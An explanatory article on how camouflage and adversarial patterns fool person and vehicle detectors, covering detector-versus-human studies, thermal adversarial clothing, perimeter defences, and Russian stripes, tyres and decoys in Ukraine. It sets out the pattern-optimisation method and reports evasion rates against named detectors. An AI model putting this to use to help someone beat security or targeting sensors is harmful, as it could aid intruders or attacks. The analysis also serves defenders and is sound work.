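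The clue is less reliable where animals follow regular paths, or where staff and delivery drivers head for the same building as the intruder. At a busy site, walking to the door is normal, and a sensor that detects only whether a person is present can't distinguish an intruder from an employee.

The act that distinguishes an intruder from background can also come too late for guards to stop him. Wagner and Soto pointed out that an attacker may not mind being detected once the harm is done. If an intruder passes for an animal until he reaches the last fence, and the building is 20 metres beyond it, the guards have a few seconds after the first convincing alarm before he reaches the door.

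## Does camouflage work on a detector as it does on an eye?

Soldiers use paint, cloth, branches and nets to hide from human eyes, and the same materials often lower a trained detector's score. But detectors and people rely on partly different cues, so some camouflage works much better on one than on the other. Researchers have exploited this difference by computing adversarial patterns, which lower a detector's score when someone prints, wears or heats them.

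### What ordinary camouflage does to a detector's features

Most detectors that look for people in images are neural networks, which process an image in layers. The early layers respond to local contrasts such as edges and textures. Later layers combine those responses into larger features, such as an arm or the outline of a body, and the last layers turn those features into a score.

Background matching gives clothing the colour, brightness and texture of its surroundings, which weakens the edges between them. If grass has a brightness of 100 in the image and a plain jacket has a brightness of 120, the jacket's outline has a contrast of 20 all the way round. A jacket with a brightness of 102 has a contrast of only 2, which the camera's noise may hide.

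Disruptive patterns add strong edges in the wrong places. If a jacket has patches with brightness values of 100 and 160, its outline vanishes wherever a dark patch meets grass of similar brightness, while contrasts of 60 appear between patches inside the jacket. The network receives many edges, but they trace the patches instead of a sleeve or a shoulder. Duijnhouwer (2026) notes in *Mapping Parameter Space Using Human Detection Metrics* that a manual for the British Home Guard set out such principles in 1941.

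Thermal concealment uses insulation, foliage or a net to bring the surface facing the camera closer to the temperature of its surroundings, much as background matching does with colour. Materials chosen for their colour may not do this well. *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance* reports a Czech field trial in which Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues asked 23 military students to look for six objects, including mortars, decoys and a vehicle under a net, at 150 to 400 metres. A thermal scope was effective at revealing people and vehicles behind vegetation or camouflage materials. The trial had no learned detector, so it shows that the heat reached the sensor but not how a detector would have classified it.

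Background matching and distracting contrasts also cause errors in models built to find camouflaged objects. *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) gives one example of each. A ghost pipefish had the same texture as the rock beside it, and the model couldn't separate the two cleanly. In another image, the model picked out a high-contrast striped object and missed the real target.

### People and a detector on the same images

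The most direct comparison is in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pasted a photograph of one man into a bush scene and a street scene at many distances. His suit took its colours from one of the two scenes and was either plain or had a fractal pattern, which repeats similar shapes at many sizes, as natural scenery does. They recorded the confidence score that YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector, gave for the presence of a person.

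Six observers then searched 64 of the images, four times each. They also measured how far to the side of the man they could look and still recognise him as a person. A smaller angle means better camouflage.

The detector and the observers mostly agreed about which images were hard. The detector's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.76 with this angle and −0.65 with the time observers took to find the man, where 1 or −1 is a perfect match. *Camouflage assessment machine and human* also reports a high correlation between people and a machine on military patterns, though its machine was a hand-designed model of human vision, not a trained detector.

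The averages in the Dutch study reveal a difference that the correlations hide:

| Change to the suit | Detector's mean confidence | Observers' angle, bush scene | Observers' angle, street scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colours that match the scene | 0.77 → 0.63 | 6.4° → 5.3° | 7.6° → 6.5° |
| Fractal pattern instead of a plain colour | 0.85 → 0.55 | 6.3° → 5.4° | 7.3° → 6.8° |

Matching the colours helped a little more than the fractal pattern against people, but only about half as much as the pattern against the detector. The fractal pattern had no clear effect on how long observers took to find the man. The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the detector's averages cover many more positions and include suits without realistic shading, which the observers never saw.

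The fractal suit in bush colours accounts for much of the gap. In the street scene, the detector became more confident about this suit as the man got further away, although distance usually makes people harder to detect. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that at close range the dark and light shapes broke up his body, so that an arm seemed to be missing. From further away, the pattern blurred and his outline returned. People can recognise a person from a small part of the body, and the human observers pointed to the wrong place in only four of 1,536 trials.

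That human advantage may not help a guarded site. If an operator receives a video clip only when the detector raises an alarm, an intruder the detector misses can get through even though anyone watching would have spotted him.

The team also filmed a real person in Dutch woodland camouflage walking through a forest for about a minute. The detector found him in most of the images, even though it processed each one separately and so couldn't use his movement. It did worse when he knelt or stood partly behind a tree, and it missed him when he squatted. Human observers found him within about 0.75 seconds in all 14 images they were shown. The detector had also found him in all 14, with a confidence of at least 0.26, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would do on the images it missed.

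Van der Burg and colleagues tested one small detector, and they note that newer ones may perform better. Their study still shows that a camouflage pattern can rank differently against a person than against a model. The review *Evaluation Techniques for Modern Military Camouflage (2025)* stresses that armies need ways to evaluate patterns against both.

### How far training on camouflaged examples helps

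If camouflage works because the model has seen few examples of it, more examples should help. Pijarowski, Wolpert and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Grounded SAM for self-supervised frugal camouflaged human detection*, tested this with a model called HitNet that other researchers had trained to find camouflaged animals. They retrained it on varying numbers of images of camouflaged people in forests. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the pixels that the model marks match the person's true shape:

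| Images of camouflaged people used in training | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.564 |
| 5 | 0.618 |
| 30 | 0.734 |
| 480 | 0.828 |

Training on 30 images produced almost two-thirds of the improvement that training on 480 did. That is encouraging for a site that can stage a few dozen examples, but the training and test images came from the same collection.

A general-purpose model that the team prompted with the word "soldier" scored 0.722 without any retraining. That score doesn't show that retraining is unnecessary, because every image in the test contained exactly one person, which gave an advantage to a model that always marked something. On 1,068 images with nobody in them, the general model marked 68% of all pixels as a soldier, compared with 1.7% for the fully retrained HitNet. With these settings, the general model would be useless on a perimeter, where almost every image is empty.

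Vehicles give a similar picture. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage and tested it on photographs of camouflaged ones. They then added training images in which an image-editing model had drawn camouflage onto the same vehicles. For comparison, they trained another version on images with black bars drawn across them. Their measure is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both naming the vehicle correctly and drawing an accurate box around it:

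| Test images | Trained without camouflage | Black bars added | Synthetic camouflage added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral material | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |
| All camouflaged vehicles | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |

Foliage and nets reduced the detector's performance the most. Stein and colleagues explain that both cover parts of the vehicle and break up its outline, while multi-spectral material, which armies use to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor, changes the surface but leaves the shape largely intact. The test used ordinary photographs, so it doesn't measure how well that material works against thermal cameras or radar.

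Training on synthetic camouflage recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points that the detector had lost. Black bars, which look nothing like camouflage, recovered 5.8 points on their own, probably because they taught the detector to recognise vehicles from the parts that remain visible. The rest of the gain depended on realism. The editing model drew multi-spectral material poorly, and the score for that material didn't improve until the team adapted the model using 14 pairs of images. That score then rose to as much as 79.8, but the overall score fell somewhat.

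These scores overstate how well camouflage hides a vehicle. Most of the test photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was plainly visible, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. A detector that boxed a camouflaged howitzer but labeled it a tank would score lower on this test, yet it would still alert a guard who only needed to know that a vehicle was there.

*Toward Realistic Camouflaged Object Detection (2025)* argues that retraining only a model's last layer does little to help it detect camouflaged objects, because the earlier layers already produce very similar features for the target and its background. *Rethinking Camouflage Image Generation towards a Training-Free Paradigm (2026)* added synthetic camouflage images to the training data of two specialised detectors and improved most of their scores.

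Retraining can't help if the camera's noise hides the jacket's contrast of 2, just as it failed with the brief fence cuts at ReKon.

### Patterns computed against the detector

A camouflage designer usually starts from the surroundings and tries to resemble them. The designer of an adversarial pattern starts from the detector and searches for whatever lowers its score, even if the result is a garish patch that no human would overlook. The search solves this problem:

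choose the pattern P, from an allowed set, that minimises E[ S( R(P, t) ) ]

- The allowed set contains the patterns that someone could actually make, such as those within the range of colours a printer can produce.
- t is one set of conditions: the angle, distance and light, the folds in the cloth, and the errors introduced by printing.
- R(P, t) is the image that a camera would record of a person wearing P under those conditions.
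- S is the detector's score for the person in that image.
- E is the average over many values of t, drawn at random from the range of conditions that the designer expects.

Without the average, the search tends to find a pattern that works in one image but fails as soon as the person turns. Researchers call this averaging "expectation over transformation".

A computed pattern can lower a detector's score much more than a random one. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the wearer can change each pixel by 0.1. A wearer who knows the weights can make every change lower the score, for a total effect of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the typical effect is 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.1. Knowing the weights therefore makes the same amount of change a hundred times as effective. Real detectors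 behave roughly like weighted sums when the changes are small.

The conditions t in the formula are in effect the pattern's training distribution, so the pattern may fail at distances or in postures that its designer didn't simulate, just as a detector may fail on people who crawl if it wasn't trained on them.

In 2019, Thys and colleagues printed a computer-generated patch that a person could hold in front of their body to hide from a person detector. In 2020, Xu and colleagues made an adversarial T-shirt whose design accounted for how cloth wrinkles as the wearer moves. In physical tests, the shirt evaded the detector YOLOv2 in 57% of images, but only from the front.

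Patterns for thermal cameras need differences in temperature instead of ink. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier attempts. They began with a board of small light bulbs and later made clothing with insulating material on the outside. The clothing looked strange and took seven people 15 days to make.

### Thermal clothing designed on a 3D model

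Zhu and colleagues' newer clothing has its insulation on the inside, so it looks ordinary to the eye. They computed the layout on a 3D model of a clothed person, which let them average over every viewing direction. They targeted YOLOv9, a detector they had retrained on thermal street images.

Eight volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a thermal camera. The team took 6,000 images from 100 videos and counted a person as missed if the detector's score stayed below 0.7 or its box didn't overlap them well enough:

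| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Insulation in random places | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Insulation in computed places | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The comparison with random placement is the most useful part of the experiment because both garments contained the same amount of insulation, so the layout must account for most of the effect. Insulating the whole body works less well. Zhu and colleagues' earlier research found that fully insulated clothing was only weakly effective, perhaps because an evenly cool figure still has a person's outline.

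Further tests suggest that the pattern works best in conditions like those it was trained on. In training, the simulated person stood with their arms hanging, at 2.5 to 5 metres. Real wearers in that pose evaded detection in 81% of images, but this fell to 61% when they crossed their arms and 56% when they sat with crossed arms. The clothing worked in at least 78% of images out to 8 metres, then quickly lost its effect. It was also less effective in hot weather, when the insulation and the body have similar temperatures. In fog and on hillsides, it still worked in about three-quarters of images.

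The choice of detector mattered more than the weather. A garment computed for YOLOv9 evaded the closely related YOLOv8 in 50% of images but evaded DINO, which has a different design, in only 19%. When the team computed a new layout against three detectors at once, those figures rose to 68% and 57%, although neither YOLOv8 nor DINO was among the three. Such a garment can therefore still help an intruder who doesn't know which model a site uses, but less than the headline figures suggest.

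Clothing meant to work on both visible and thermal cameras has to do so with the same surface, so a change that improves the thermal pattern may spoil the visible one. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026), a survey, describes progress from a single patch that affects both kinds of camera to clothing whose pattern appears only when the wearer heats it. Such clothing would let someone look ordinary to guards until shortly before reaching the camera.

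Vehicle patterns have usually been tested on scale models, and they tend to work less well on full-size vehicles outdoors. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach (2026)* used a 1:24 scale model and found a trade-off between fooling detectors and staying inconspicuous to people. Duijnhouwer likewise notes that when a computer both generates and judges patterns, they tend to suit one vision model instead of human eyes. Clothing that evades a camera is of little use to an intruder if it attracts a guard's attention.

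### Why success in single images overstates the danger

Zhu and colleagues' 80% is the share of images in which the detector missed the person, but an intruder has to be missed throughout an approach. If the misses were independent, the person would escape notice in all 30 images taken over ten seconds only about 0.1% of the time (0.8^30). If instead every miss had a cause that lasted the whole ten seconds, the person would escape 80% of the time. The actual rate is somewhere between the two, but it can't be worked out from the published figures because they pool images from different people and positions.

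Tracking software can use the occasional detections. Suppose a site raises an alarm when at least three images in a group of ten contain a detection, and misses are independent from one image to the next. The wearer would then trigger an alarm in 32% of groups and would have a 98% chance of triggering at least one alarm in ten groups, which take about half a minute at three images a second. Once the software has started a track, it can also predict the person's position and continue the track through images without a detection.

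Distance gives the defender more chances to detect an intruder. Someone who walks towards a camera from 30 metres away takes about 15 seconds to come within 8 metres, the distance at which the thermal clothing began to fail. This helps only if the camera has enough resolution to detect a person at that range. Long range also blurs the pattern. With the camera from the traffic-circle example, a detail 5 centimetres wide would cover about three pixels at 30 metres and less than a third of a pixel at 300 metres.

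Attacks can also make a tracker assign one person's path to someone else or follow people who aren't there, as Dela Cruz and colleagues describe. Losing someone's identity is serious for a system that follows a suspect through a crowd. It matters less at a fence, where any path towards the building should raise an alarm. Even there, many false tracks could wear down the operators, as real nuisance alarms do.

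The camera and its settings also change the result. Cameras differ in resolution, colour and image processing, and Dela Cruz and colleagues report that designs that appear to work often fail when the camera or distance changes. Zhu and colleagues found that their clothing evaded detection more often as the detection threshold rose, so a site that raises its threshold to reduce nuisance alarms also makes such clothing more effective.

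A second sensor may detect someone the first misses. The thermal clothing looks like an ordinary coat, so in daylight a visible-light camera should detect its wearer about as well as it detects anyone else. If that camera missed 7% of people, and its misses were independent of the thermal detector's, both would miss the wearer about 6% of the time. This benefit depends on either camera being able to raise the alarm alone. If both had to detect the wearer, the wearer would get through 81% of the time.

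### Do intruders need computed patterns?

The Marines who beat DARPA's robot used a cardboard box, a fir tree and somersaults. Several researchers have argued that defenders should generally expect methods like these, which involve no computation.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised the field for concentrating on changes to an image too small for a human to notice. Few real attackers are limited to such changes. Someone who wants cars to ignore a stop sign can cover it or knock it over instead of designing subtle stickers for it. They asked researchers to start from what a plausible attacker wants and can do. For a perimeter, that means testing people who crawl and hide before testing people in clothing with patterns computed to fool the detector.

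Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) added evidence from industry in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. A gradient measures how each pixel affects the score, as the weights do in the simplified detector above. In one case study, they examined fraudulent web pages that had caused trouble for a company's image-based phishing detector. The fraudsters had relied on simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping logos. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should consider the resources an attack requires, since people rarely use a sophisticated method when a simple one works.

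In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, also judged that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic papers imply. Such attacks require detailed knowledge of the target model and are hard to carry out physically. Simpler methods are often cheaper and at least as effective. Wartime improvisations such as stripes on trucks and tyres on aircraft fit this view, though it is usually unclear how well they work.

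One objection is that these arguments rely on known attacks. A phishing page leaves a record that an analyst can inspect later, but an intruder whom a detector missed may leave none. Phishers can also easily make thousands of attempts and don't mind if most fail, whereas someone planning to enter a military base may get one attempt and could reasonably spend months preparing for it.

Clothing designed to fool detectors has also become cheaper to make since 2022. Zhu and colleagues' earlier clothing took a team two weeks to make, and their newer design needs less material and labour. Many detectors are free to download, so an attacker can compute a pattern against several of them without using the site's own. Once someone publishes a working pattern, other people can copy it without knowing the mathematics. These points weaken RAND's argument about expertise more than its argument about alternatives,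 because crawling, foliage and darkness are still free.

The best evidence would come from a trial in which the same people approached the same sensors in ordinary clothes, in standard camouflage, behind a screen of branches and in a computed pattern. Existing experiments cover only parts of this comparison. Van der Burg and colleagues designed their fractal suit without using the detector, and it reduced the detector's confidence by about a third. Zhu and colleagues' computed layout produced three times the miss rate of a random layout, but at distances so short that an intruder would already be standing in front of the camera.

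On this evidence, computed patterns are a real threat to a single camera that watches people at close range, particularly if it runs a well-known public model. They are a smaller worry at a long perimeter with several kinds of sensor. An intruder there would also struggle to check the pattern beforehand, because he would have to test it on the site's detector or a close copy, whereas he can judge by eye whether a coat matches the grass.

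## What have armies at war done to fool machine vision?

In the war in Ukraine, both armies use drones and missiles that can pick out targets from camera images. The learned detector is on the weapon, and soldiers and drivers on the ground try to evade it. Since 2023, Russian forces have laid tyres on bombers, painted trucks in black-and-white stripes and put mannequins beside roads. Many photographs show these measures, but published accounts give no detection rates for them, and most explanations of their purpose come from outside observers.

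### Tyres on bombers

In late summer 2023, satellite images showed tyres covering the wings and part of the fuselage of Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times, and some observers thought the tyres were improvised armour.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* sets out another explanation, which the site first proposed in 2023. Ukraine had recently acquired cruise missiles that find their targets by comparing infrared camera images with stored ones. Tyres would break up the expected shape of the wings. They might also change the aircraft's appearance in infrared, since rubber and metal warm and cool at different rates.

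The article treats a 2024 statement by Schuyler Moore as confirmation. Moore was chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. She said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above when it has tyres on its wings.

Moore's statement is better evidence that tyres confuse computer vision than that Russian commanders used them for that purpose. She was well placed to know how such models perform, but she gave no figures and did not say how she knew what the commanders intended. She was also talking about computer vision in general. A missile that matches images by a fixed rule may not contain a trained model, so her statement doesn't show that tyres have ever caused a missile to miss.

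### The June 2025 strike on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks. The service says it hit 41 aircraft, though others dispute the count. The better evidence is that people flew the drones, although early reports credited artificial intelligence. The attack therefore probably did not test whether tyres laid on aircraft fool machine vision.

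CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* describes how pilots outside Russia received video and sent commands over Russian mobile phone networks. President Zelenskyy said there were 117 drones, each with its own pilot, according to Newswav's *Kyiv releases new drone footage of Operation ‘Spiderweb’ as more details emerge*. In the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, the agency's head also said that its best drone operators had gathered at a control point for the attack.

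In *We have the technology!*, Michael Winberg, a master sergeant in the Swedish Armed Forces, reconstructs the attack from the released videos. In his account, most drones flew a planned route with the help of GPS and then hovered until a pilot took over. The pilot steered the drone to a weak spot on an aircraft and detonated it.

The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* credits a combination of autonomous algorithms and manual control. But the only use of AI it specifies is that some drones switched to a pre-planned route after losing their signal. Ordinary autopilot software can do that without recognising anything.

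The story that the drones had learned to recognise bombers from museum aircraft has a weak source. Winberg traces it to Clash Report, a Turkish social media account that posted it on the day of the attack without giving a source. Euromaidan Press's *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* repeated a similar claim from the same account, and United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, said the training took place at an aviation museum in Poltava.

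CSIS takes the story more seriously. It reports that planners studied museum aircraft to find their weak points, and judges that images of those aircraft "likely" became training data for software that helped the pilots aim. It also says no autonomous strikes have been publicly confirmed. But the hits could have been precise without a trained model, because the planners could have shown the pilots where to aim.

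An online article called *Operation Spiderweb* describes footage of a Tu-95 burning while covered with tyres. If the description is right, the tyres did not save that aircraft from a drone with a human pilot. The pilot could see that it was a bomber, so the attack is not evidence about machine vision. Even to learn whether tyres worked as armour, an analyst would need to know how many aircraft had them and how many drones attacked aircraft with and without them. The published videos show only what the security service chose to release.

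### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold black-and-white stripes began to circulate. Ukraine had been attacking Russian supply routes far behind the front. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, citing *The Telegraph*, reports that such strikes quadrupled between February and May. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May.

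Many of these attacks used the Hornet, an American-made drone that reportedly costs $4,600 to $6,000. Its developers reportedly trained its targeting software on thousands of hours of video of Russian military vehicles. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, the software can flag an object for a human operator, and once the operator selects it, the drone completes the attack by itself.

One Russian military blogger described the zebra stripes painted on Russian trucks in Ukraine as an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, and another named the Hornet drone specifically. But one of these bloggers doubted that the stripes would work against modern algorithms, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana.

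Two engineers told RFE/RL why the painted pattern might fool the Hornet's software. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that a pattern missing from the training images would affect the detector's performance. Forest-green paint and the "Z" that marks many Russian vehicles would be obvious cues for a model to learn. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the painted pattern pushes the trucks out of distribution, meaning that they no longer resemble the training images. Both reasoned from how such models generally work, and neither reported a test on the Hornet's software.

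UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"* quotes analysts at the Ukrainian site Defense Express, who saw no sense in copying the Royal Navy's "dazzle" paint of the First World War. That paint was meant to make a ship's course, speed and distance hard to judge through optical instruments, and a trained model doesn't work like a naval rangefinder. They are right about the difference, but a model could still miss a striped truck because its training data included none.

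It is unclear how much painted stripes hinder a detector, if at all. In camouflage tests by Stein and colleagues, material that left a vehicle's shape largely intact lowered the detector's score much less than foliage or netting did. Paint also leaves a truck's outline, wheels and cab unchanged, so its effect may be small too. But strong stripes add many false edges, which the material in that test may not have done.

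Paint also does little to hide a hot engine. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on thermal imaging. Ukrainian drones reportedly use both thermal and ordinary cameras. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, was less definite, because the outcome also depends on how the software combines the two kinds of image and on whether the paint changes the truck's heat signature.

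### When stripes could change the outcome

Stripes are most likely to matter while the software is searching for targets, as Newdick (2026) notes in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. Newdick adds that a person watching the video will find a striped truck more conspicuous than a green one. Once an operator has selected the truck, the drone only has to keep following it, and bold markings might make that easier.

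The benefit therefore depends on how closely people watch. Suppose the software flags a truck with probability s, and the operator independently notices it with probability h. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − h)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that stripes cut s from 80% to 40%:

| Operator's attention | Chance operator notices truck unaided | Plain truck found | Striped truck found |
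| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One drone | 70% | 94% | 82% |
| Several drones | 10% | 82% | 46% |

The same paint protects the truck much better when the operator has little attention to spare. Even the first row may overstate the protection, since it assumes that the stripes don't help the operator notice the truck.

*The Economist* reported in July 2026, in an article Infobae published in Spanish, that people still flew most combat drones remotely. But Ukraine was aiming to produce 10 million drones that year, and the magazine expected software to take over more of the work as the number of drones grew.

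The Ukrainian responses are hard to interpret. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, said the paint would not stop his operators from burning the trucks, according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that Russian forces kept testing new camouflage and that Ukraine kept adapting, but wouldn't give details. He also said a human authorises every strike.

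Three days after that report, Brave1 posted that Ukraine was "adapting even faster" (Darik News, *Русия използва камуфлаж от Първата световна война срещу украинските дронове*, 2026). Brave1 and Kolesnyk would have good reason to say these things whether or not the stripes worked.

### What each repainting and retraining costs

Humphreys predicted that Ukraine would need to retrain its models on thousands of images of striped trucks, and that Russia could then change the pattern, forcing Ukraine to retrain them again.

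A second pattern, with leaf-like swirls, had already appeared, and RFE/RL suggested that the cycle might be under way. That is doubtful, because Newdick's article of 1 June shows both patterns only days after the first reports of stripes. Ukraine would have had very little time to retrain its software, and Russia very little time to notice and respond. Different units may have painted their trucks differently.

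Before a model can be retrained, somebody has to notice that it is failing to recognise a certain kind of target. People then collect and label images, retrain the model, check that it still recognises everything else, and load it onto the drones. Moore said that if it takes six months to teach a model about tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

The advantage depends on how quickly each side adapts. If retraining takes R days and the other side introduces a new pattern every P days, the model is untrained on the current pattern for a fraction R/P of the time, capped at 1. With Moore's six months for retraining and a new pattern every three months, the model is always untrained on the current pattern. If retraining takes ten days instead, each pattern works for only about 11% of the time it is in use.

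Collecting images may not be the slowest step. Pijarowski and colleagues got most of their measured improvement from a few dozen images. A Ukrainian team could also use an image-editing model to add stripes to its old truck images, as Stein and colleagues did with camouflage, instead of waiting for thousands of new ones. Noticing the problem can be harder, because a detector doesn't record the trucks it misses. In this case, social media posts revealed the pattern within days.

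Ukraine also risks introducing new mistakes when it retrains its models. Marijan warned that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a similar-looking logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. The roads carry civilian traffic as well as military trucks, so each new version needs testing on harmless vehicles. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that drone operators were still needed to adapt and retrain models for new environments.

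Russia can paint one truck cheaply, but repainting a whole fleet takes time. The stripes also become a liability once the model has been trained to recognise them. A green truck might belong to a civilian, but nothing else on the road looks like a striped truck, so Newdick suggests that drones could be trained to hunt for the pattern. Repainting the truck green wouldn't help much if the retrained model still recognised green trucks.

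Using many paint patterns at once would be harder to counter than replacing one with another. Newdick says it is unclear how well software could cope with an endless supply of them. But a model trained on images of dozens of paint schemes would also learn to rely less on paint, and could rely more on wheels, cabs and outlines. In the long run, that might make detectors much harder to fool with paint.

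### Mannequins, mock guns and other decoys

A decoy is an object made to be mistaken for a target. In November 2026 the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published a twelve-second video of what it described as fake Russian firing positions along roads in occupied territory. Photographs showed pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026). The mock crews resembled the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones.

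Several outlets reported that the mannequins were there to deceive drones that use machine vision, but this was a guess. Berliner Zeitung attributes the guess to Exilenova+. Focus's *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг* says that the original source did not state a purpose and attributes the inference to analysts at the Ukrainian site Militarnyi. UNN says there is no reliable information on whether the tactic works.

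The mannequins would make sense even if the drones used no AI, because Ukrainian drone operators had been attacking the real teams since at least May and fake ones could draw some of those attacks. In 2024, UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, citing *The Telegraph*, described earlier Russian mannequins that were probably meant to fool human drone pilots. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House pointed out that Russian soldiers often play dead when they see a drone, so mannequins could make pilots unsure whether they were attacking the right target.

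Russia and Ukraine both use decoys widely. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft on its airfields, including beside the tyre-covered bombers at Engels-2. The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had supplied 250 replicas of guns and radars. The commander of Ukraine's air force said in 2024 that Russian missiles had hit dummy aircraft and air-defence launchers, according to Berliner Zeitung. However, his side had set out the decoys, and people rather than software may well have chosen those targets from reconnaissance images.

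A convincing decoy has to match whatever the sensor measures. A thermal camera could expose an unheated mannequin even if it looked perfect in daylight. In *Война муляжей и мистификаций*, Suciu describes plywood howitzers that soldiers can assemble in minutes and more elaborate decoys that move or give off realistic heat. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, and that a decoy also had to imitate the activity around a real aircraft.

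The clearest accounts of decoys wasting an enemy's resources involve radar and don't depend on a trained model making a mistake. Russia sends cheap unarmed drones alongside armed ones, and fits the unarmed ones with a lens that strengthens their radar echo so that they look like a threat. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, puts the price of these decoys below $10,000, compared with several hundred thousand to several million dollars for a Western interceptor missile. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500, which removes much of the decoys' advantage.

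Édouard Maurin, who fought in Ukraine, discloses in his article that he later founded a company that develops decoys. He argues that deception should now target automated recognition as well as human commanders, but calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a decoy to work best when it is new, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label a known fake. His candour about his business and the lack of evidence makes the article more useful than most, but he still has a commercial interest in armies accepting his general argument.

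### Why a broader model can be easier to bait

Tyres and stripes are meant to make the software miss a real target. A decoy causes a false detection, which can waste a drone and reveal that an attack is under way. On a road with civilian traffic, a false detection can also kill bystanders.

An operator who checks the software's detections can reject a mannequin, but he will miss a truck that the software didn't flag unless he spots it himself. False detections also leave better evidence than misses. If a drone dives at a dummy, its video may show the mistake, and its developers can add that image to the training data, whereas a miss often leaves them with nothing to add.

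Training a model to recognise more unusual targets can make it more vulnerable to decoys. If it learns to accept trucks with stripes, under nets or with half their outline missing, a rough plywood copy needs fewer accurate details to fool it. De Cubber mentioned the same problem with buses, saying that a model trained to find military buses shouldn't generalise to school buses.

Imagine a road with 90 ordinary military trucks, ten striped ones and 50 decoys. Both models in this invented example flag 90% of the ordinary trucks, but the broader one is more tolerant of everything else:

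| Model | Striped trucks flagged | Decoys flagged | Real trucks among all flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 3 of 10 | 10 of 50 | 84 of 94 (89%) |
| Broad | 8 of 10 | 30 of 50 | 89 of 119 (75%) |

The broader model flags five more real trucks and 20 more decoys. If the army used a $6,000 drone to attack each flagged object, it would waste $120,000 on the extra decoys. That might still be worthwhile if the five trucks carried fuel or ammunition, but the army would pay for about five attacks to destroy each additional truck.

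A model can become broader and avoid this trade-off by relying on something that real trucks have and decoys lack, such as a warm engine or movement along the road. It would then recognise a striped truck and still reject a plywood one. To fool it, an enemy would have to heat the decoy or make it move, which costs more than building a plain plywood one.

### Measuring the effect of the stripes

Counting the trucks that drones destroy in a month would not be enough to show whether stripes work, because chance could easily make the count misleading. Suppose that 5% of the trucks on these roads had stripes and that Ukraine again made 130 strikes in a month. About 6.5 of those strikes should hit striped trucks if the paint had no effect, and about 3.3 if it halved a truck's risk. Even with useless paint, three or fewer strikes would hit striped trucks about 11% of the time.

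The comparison also requires knowing what share of all trucks had stripes, which nobody can learn from videos of strikes. The stripes would look less effective than they are if Russia paints the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, or if Ukrainian units prefer to publish videos of striped trucks burning.

A controlled trial would be much simpler. Either army could fly the same drone over plain and striped trucks on a training ground, at several distances and with both kinds of camera, and compare the software's scores. The trial could be done in a few days, but the army would have good reason to keep the results secret.

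## How are intrusion sensors tested against people who try to beat them?

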